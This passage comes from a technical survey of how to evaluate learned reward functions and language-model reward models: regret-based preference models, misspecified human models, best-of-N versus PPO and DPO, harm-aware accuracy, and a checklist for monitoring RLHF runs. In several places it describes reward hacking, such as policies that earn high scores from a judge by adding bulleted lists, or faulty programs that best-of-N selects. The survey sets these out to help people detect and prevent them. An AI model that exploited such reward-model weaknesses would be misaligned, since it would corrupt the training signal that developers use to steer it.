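Learning a reward function also requires an assumption about what people are judging. For short clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that people judge the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care about where a clip begins and ends.

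Suppose every step costs a delivery van 1 and the van starts four steps from its goal, where it earns nothing extra. In one clip it drives two steps towards the goal, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split, but most people would probably prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the regret of each clip instead:

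regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward the van can still earn from a given position. Driving towards the goal has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and driving away has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

The researchers taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons of clips. They then predicted people's choices from the true rewards, fitting only the scale. The average log-likelihood on held-out choices was −0.62 with the partial-return model and −0.57 with the regret model, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The regret model, which predicted better, also led to near-optimal driving more often when they learned reward functions from small sets of comparisons.

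If the robot's actions have predictable results, the two assumptions lead to the same predictions for complete trajectories that start in the same place. The difference between them therefore matters for short clips, but not for complete drink deliveries that meet these conditions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. In one experiment with the same delivery game, they taught ten people to judge clips by partial return and ten to judge them by regret, while a control group of ten received no such training. Partial return correctly predicted 76% of the partial-return group's answers, compared with 54% of the control group's. But the reward functions learned from the partial-return group's answers led to worse driving.

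The researchers trace this to a weakness of the partial-return model. Suppose the learned reward for each step is +1 instead of −1. The van can then earn more by driving around forever than by reaching its goal. But the total reward of any clip in which the van drives for three steps rises by 6, so the difference between two such clips stays the same, and comparing such clips cannot distinguish the two reward functions. Comparing one of them with a clip in which the van arrives before the third step can, because the van earns nothing after it arrives.

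Randomly generated clips contained too few early arrivals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal in fewer than three steps and the other was still driving after three. A program generated the answers for these pairs from the true rewards. The partial-return model then led to near-optimal driving more often, whatever the amount of training data. Some of the improvement might have come from the more accurate answers. But the extra pairs made little difference to the regret model, which does not have this weakness, so the researchers' explanation is probably at least partly right.

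In another experiment, people learned to judge by regret in the delivery game and then compared clips from a different game. Regret predicted about 73% of answers correctly, both for this group and for a group without this training. But the reward functions learned from the trained group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This could be chance, since each group had only ten people and the researchers judged the behaviour from graphs without a significance test.

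In both experiments, the researchers measured predictions using the true rewards, which they had taught the participants. The results show how closely people followed a model of choice, but not how well the learned reward functions would have predicted new answers.

A wrong assumption about how people choose can still lead to good behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return. The learner then recovers each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, and treats it as the reward. The best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so the learner can still choose well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this may explain why the partial-return model did well with answers from people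 trained to judge by regret.

Other mistaken assumptions do more damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who planned badly in various ways. Treating them all as noisy but otherwise good planners harmed the learned rewards far more than the differences between their ways of planning did. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk towards a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes good planning will infer that the person values the two rewards about equally.

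The learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to assess a cheaper alternative. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

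Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that some tiny biases in people's behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

Testing on held-out answers is a poor way to catch these mistakes, because the same person usually gives both the training and the test answers. If they were short-sighted in training, they will probably be short-sighted in the test, so a reward function that wrongly encodes this as a preference may predict their answers very well. Showing them the optimised behaviour is more likely to reveal the error, provided they can recognise a good result.

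### Finding the cause

If the two measures disagree, an evaluator should first check that the difference is larger than chance would explain, and then use the table to look for possible causes. Several rows use a reference behaviour, which is one that people have already rated highly.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions and a low rating; the learned reward is higher for the optimised behaviour than for the reference | The function overrates behaviour that was missing from its data, perhaps because of a misleading feature | Ask people to compare the two behaviours, add their answers to the training data and learn again |
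| Good predictions and a low rating; the learned reward is higher for the reference | The optimiser missed better behaviour | Search for longer, or score a fixed list of trajectories |
| Good predictions on random pairs, but behaviour slightly worse than the reference | The errors are among the best options | Test on pairs of high-scoring trajectories |
| Good predictions on short clips, but the robot never finishes the task | The reward for each step is wrong by a constant | Add comparisons in which one clip ends early |
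| Poor predictions and a high rating | The task is easy, or the training questions were mostly about the best options | Count the different optimal trajectories across posterior samples, and test good and mediocre pairs separately |
| Good accuracy, a poor log-likelihood and a high rating | The scale, the noise level or the response model is wrong | Refit the scale and noise on separate answers, then try another response model |
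| Two methods with different log-likelihoods but equal ratings | Both lead to the same behaviour, or both ratings are near the top of the scale | Compare the trajectories, then repeat the study with a harder task |
| A high rating in one setting and a low one in another | Some weights are wrong but made no difference in the first setting | Optimise and collect ratings in several settings |
| A rating that changes sharply after a few more training answers | Two very different behaviours have almost the same learned reward | Ask people to rate the runner-up as well |
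| Good predictions and a high rating, but an independent check finds faults | People cannot see the faults, as with the faulty programs that Wen and colleagues' participants approved | Check correctness directly wherever possible |

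## Checking a language model's reward model before training on it

An evaluator can quickly score all 120 drink deliveries and show the customer the highest-scoring one. Developers can't do this with a language model, because it can write an unlimited number of different answers. Training it against a reward model is also slow and expensive, so developers try to judge the reward model from test comparisons first.

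### What changes at this scale

A chatbot's reward model, trained on many people's judgements, can match most people's preferences and still mispredict a particular user's. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, took 2,830 users' questions from an existing dataset that also lists what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model gave a higher score to the answer that suited the user 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The reward models had no information about the users, and the researchers think the models beat chance because personal wishes partly overlap with what people like in general.

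Developers usually report accuracy instead of log-likelihood. A reward model is a single fitted network, so there is no posterior to average over, and some uses depend only on the order of its scores. Many recent reward models also give no probabilities, because they are language models that write out their reasoning and then name the better answer or grade an answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, note that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese language models, used such models as judges in training, and that neither team reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

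Accuracy doesn't measure the scale of the scores, which can matter in training. Developers usually maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models with identical accuracy can move the policy different distances from its starting point.

In the drink study, the test pairs and the optimised deliveries came from the same 120 trajectories. The biggest difference with a language model is that training gradually leads it to write answers unlike those in any test set, and the reward model has to score those too.

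### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N doesn't change the language model. It samples N answers from the model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. An answer can be returned only if the model generates it, so best-of-16 can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model produces a strange but high-scoring answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million.

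Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. After thousands of repetitions, the model may usually give the strange answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm of this type.

A third option, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on a fixed set of answer pairs. A reward model can label these pairs beforehand, but it doesn't have to score the new answers the language model produces as it trains.

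Testing a reward model with best-of-N takes much less compute than training on it, and can still expose faults. Frick and colleagues plotted the quality of the selected answers as the number of candidates, N, rose from 1 to 32. On programming problems, the answers selected by many reward models began to get worse as N grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a faulty program with a very high score.

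### Accuracy and later results

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects the best of 16 answers. They had an open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. Scores on the factual accuracy questions predicted the results best, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted performance in mathematics and programming well.

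The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation shows that the benchmark can weed out bad reward models, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark can identify the better of two good ones.

The results of reinforcement learning were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks before training, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO reached about 60.3 with reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so a better score made little difference once a reward model was reasonably good.

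Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. These had been adapted from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, which a different team had trained from the same base model. Results also fell when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used to train the policy. The drop remained when the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

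Seventeen runs with one starting policy are limited evidence for a general rule about origins. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, described below, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced one of the better Llama models. That experiment used DPO, so the problem may arise only when the policy keeps producing new answers during training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled test. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the copy achieved:

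ratio = (true reward after training on the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the truth − true reward at the start)

If training on the true reward raises it from 2 to 6, and training on the copy raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio of the gains is 0.75. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers call this relationship weak, because copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

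The study also tested ways to build a better test set. For PPO, accuracy predicted the results best when the preferred answers came from near the top of the true ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-N, it predicted them best when the preferred answers came from the middle and the rejected ones from lower down. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top, so mistakes there matter more. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

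### Trained models in front of human voters

Of these researchers, only Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained language models. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three models that had not had this training, and collected 12,190 blind votes from visitors.

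The copies' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. The best copy's 38-point lead over the starting model means it would win about 55% of contests between them. Training on four of the nine reward models produced copies rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of those four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine. The two best copies were trained on reward models that some of the same researchers had helped to develop, but the voting was blind.

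Accuracy on individual human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings, and accuracy in each reward model's weakest categories had a correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category, even if the average is good. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the ratings less well. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with them.

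How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots barely predicted the quality of the language model trained on it. A reward model can rank chatbots well while getting many single comparisons wrong, because its mistakes cancel out over thousands of votes. Athene-RM-70B, for example, matched only 67% of individual votes, but its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. DPO trains on single comparisons, so these mistakes affect the trained model.

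With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found the best predictors by searching through many combinations of measure and category, which tends to exaggerate how well they predict. The votes for the accuracy test, the final ratings and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena, so the relationship will probably be weaker for a developer with different users.

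Ma and colleagues tried the same kind of comparison for personal preferences, with six reward models and a very small policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and later results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For older personal benchmarks, it was 0.14 or below. With only six reward models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant. The researchers argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand pairs, but more pairs don't increase the number of models compared.

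### Equal accuracy, different training

Some differences between equally accurate reward models are easy to explain with a simple noise model. Wen, Lou and colleagues assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let d be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. An answer that scores 1 point higher is then d points better on average, and

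accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of any gain in score is real. At 90% accuracy, d is 0.90, so 90% of it is. In this model, the true reward always rises with the score, only more slowly. In the best-of-N experiments, however, the true reward rose and then fell for some reward models and held steady for others with similar accuracy. Where it fell, the reward model's errors were evidently systematic rather than independent noise. It consistently scored some kinds of bad answer too high, and best-of-N selected those answers.

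The spread of the scores also matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, summarise earlier work by Razin and colleagues (2025), who showed that a reward model can be accurate and still train slowly if it gives all of a policy's answers nearly the same score. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each answer has a number called a logit that determines how likely it is, and

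rate of change of an answer's logit = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If one reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, the good answer is 0.005 above the average. If another scores them 0.8 and 0.2, the good answer is 0.3 above the average. Both reward models order the pair correctly, but the second initially trains the policy 60 times as fast. Some algorithms divide each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, which restores the speed but magnifies any noise in the scores.

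The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers of a weak language model, whose mistakes are obvious, but almost identical scores to the answers of a stronger one. A fixed test set can't reveal this, so the developer has to score several of the policy's own answers to each prompt.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues use the same equation to show that some mistakes in a reward model hardly matter. If a bad answer scores below the policy's average, training makes it rarer, and it makes little difference whether its score is slightly or much too low. Mistakes about answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, because the equation multiplies by the answer's probability.

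A mistake in the reward model can even help. Suppose the best possible answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8, and the policy writes it 20% of the time. All other answers have a true reward of −1. The table shows how fast each logit initially changes if the reward model is perfect, and if it wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1.

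| | Perfect reward model | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's average score | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Change for the best answer | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Change for the mediocre answer | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004 |

With the perfect reward model, the mediocre answer gains about 17 times as fast as the best one. The policy soon produces it almost every time, and the best answer becomes too rare to learn from. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay training arbitrarily long. With the mistaken reward model, the policy moves directly towards the best answer. The proof treats every answer as separate. The delay may not occur if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, because learning the first can also make the second more likely.

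The researchers saw the same effect in a real language model whose answers had to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following just one sometimes taught the model only the easier rule. Rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach it both. In other cases with a similar difference in difficulty, half marks worked well.

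Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong orderings equally. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware version. A test item counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score on that prompt)

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's answers an average score of 5. If it gives the preferred answer 3 and the rejected one 4, the order is wrong, but the mistake is not counted because training will still discourage the rejected answer. If the scores are 5.5 and 6, the mistake is counted because training will encourage the rejected answer more than the preferred one.

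Harm-aware accuracy can be too forgiving. If the preferred answer was the best one available, a score of 3 is harmful, because training will make that answer rarer. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would even have 100% harm-aware accuracy. The measure is therefore best read alongside ordinary accuracy, which cannot be higher.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, repeating every combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

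With only 13 reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. The experiment is too small to establish exactly how good either measure is, but it gives little support for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning by accuracy alone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a reward model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check that reasoning as well as its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was almost identical on three sets of comparisons: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 (converted to pairs, so guessing scores 50%), and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes from PPE.

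The researchers then trained the language model Qwen3-8B with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's benchmark results improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written reasons. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could earn high rewards by adding bulleted lists to unsympathetic answers. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, write reference reasons for each comparison and check whether the judges' reasons matched them. RRM-32B's reasons didn't match in 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 37% on RewardBench 2 and 62% on PPE. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 40%, 20% and 37%.

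The share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' average results, while accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. In one case, training an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with the more accurate judge averaged 57.6 over eight benchmarks, slightly less than the 58.1 with the original judge.

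The very high correlations come from only a handful of policies, one of which had collapsed, and a single extreme result can dominate a correlation. The researchers had also trained some of the judges specifically to give matching reasons. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped it for the reason Malik and colleagues suggest. A judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict, but reading a sample takes little effort, and reasons that mention only formatting are a clear warning sign.

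### Checking the policy's own answers

All the measures so far use answers from before training, which become less relevant as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more data of the same kind will not solve this. When a reward model cannot match people's preferences perfectly, training finds the best fit for the answers in its training data. Another fit would be better once the policy produces different answers.

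New comparisons of the current policy's answers would fix this, but they cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = [π_now(preferred) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(preferred) × π_start(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the language model writes the answer, either now or at the start. If the model is now twice as likely to write the preferred answer as it was at the start, and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 6.

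An evaluator could apply the same weights to held-out comparisons to estimate the reward model's accuracy on current answers without collecting new comparisons. But a few comparisons soon dominate the estimate. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted comparisons. If the policy has begun to write something that appears in none of the old comparisons, no weighting can measure the reward model's accuracy on it.

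Ackermann and colleagues had the same difficulty and reduced the differences between the weights by raising each weight to the power of 0.001, so that a comparison with a million times the weight of another counted only 1.4% more. In summarisation, their method still raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74% for one small model and from 81% to 90% for another.

Better reward scores may not be the main reason for the improvement. The method also penalises movement away from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The new penalty alone therefore accounts for about 88% of the improvement after two rounds and 65% after three, although each figure comes from a single run.

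Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a larger model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Before training, they calibrated these estimates on 1,024 labelled answers by four other language models. They left the correct answers to the training problems out of the reward and used them to check it on all 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training.

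The first judge's calibration error was 0.074. A second judge, built from the same underlying model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. The first judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy was learning to fool it. An average reward that rose further and further above the true accuracy would have been a warning.

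| Reward used in training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

Training the policy with the calibrated judge worked as well as training it with the correct answers. But the calibrated judge beat the one with nearly twice the calibration error by only 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. On 57% of the prompts it saw in training, the policy got all eight of its attempts right or all eight wrong, so there was nothing useful to learn from comparing them, however good the judge was.

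When the researchers trained only on hard problems, the judge became overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A check that averaged over easy and hard problems could have missed this. On separate programming problems, answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. Refitting the calibration with 100 labelled programs reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

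This is the most direct evidence here that a reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. But the company was testing its own judge, with one run per reward and 100 training steps, in a subject with clear right answers. For open-ended questions, a developer would need people to judge samples of the policy's answers throughout training.

### What stood in for human judgement

The studies differ in what they counted as a good result, and this limits what each can show.

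| Study | What judged the final answers |
|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Blind votes by Chatbot Arena visitors |
| Malik and colleagues | Standard benchmarks |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Another of the ten reward models |
| Shang and colleagues | Another reward model, with a GPT model as a further check |
| Lai and colleagues | Standard benchmarks, including some graded by language models |
| Ma and colleagues | A language model with each user's list of wishes |
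| Ackermann and colleagues | A larger reward model, with a GPT model as a further check |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Correct answers to mathematics problems |

Using a reward model as the ground truth makes large experiments practical, and its scores are perfectly consistent. However, it may share faults with the reward models under test. The ten reward models in the experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues all started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, apart from the reversed labels. If all ten overrated long answers, the experiment would count longer answers as a real improvement.

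Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings about which answer was better in 97.5% of pairs. But they had built each pair so that one answer met the user's wishes and the other did not. Two trained policies will usually differ much less clearly.

Benchmarks with correct answers avoid shared faults, but they cannot measure whether people like an answer's tone or length. Human votes can measure this, though voters may approve of wrong answers. The policies in all these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

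### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, so that a developer can reject a bad reward model before paying for the expensive ones.

1. **Decide how the reward model will be used.** For best-of-N, a good benchmark score is a fairly reliable guide. For reinforcement learning, treat it only as a minimum requirement.
2. **Reject weak candidates with a public benchmark.** Compare their worst categories as well as their averages, and ignore small differences between the leaders.
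3. **Check the origins.** For reinforcement learning, prefer a reward model built from the same language model as the policy and trained on similar prompts. If the best candidate has other origins, try its recipe on your own model.
4. **Collect new human comparisons.** Have the policy write several answers to each of your own prompts, and use people whose judgements were not in the training data. Include pairs in which both answers score highly, since reinforcement learning will push the policy towards such answers.
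5. **Calculate ordinary and harm-aware accuracy, and the spread of scores for each prompt.** If most of the spreads are close to zero, training will be slow or noisy. If the reward model writes reasons, read a sample of those behind its correct verdicts.
6. **Try best-of-N with increasing N.** Ask people to compare the answers chosen from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates without telling them which is which. If quality falls as N rises, find out what the high-scoring bad answers have in common and add comparisons that include them.
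7. **Do a short training run, and repeat it with random rewards.** Any improvement that also appears with random rewards does not come from the reward model. Evaluate the same policy twice to see how much the results vary by chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor got 74.85% and 73.90% from one unchanged model.
8. **Keep checking during the full run.** At fixed intervals, have people judge a random sample of the policy's latest answers, and separate easy prompts from hard ones. A sample of 100 measures the share of acceptable answers to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5. Decide beforehand how large a fall in quality will stop the run if the reward is still rising.
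9. **Update the reward model when it starts to fail.** If the order of its scores is still right but the probabilities are wrong, recalibrate it on about 100 new labels for each type of task. If the order is wrong, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain it.
10. **Have people compare the finished policy with the starting one.** Use new prompts and hide which model wrote which answer. Wherever an answer can be right or wrong, check that separately.
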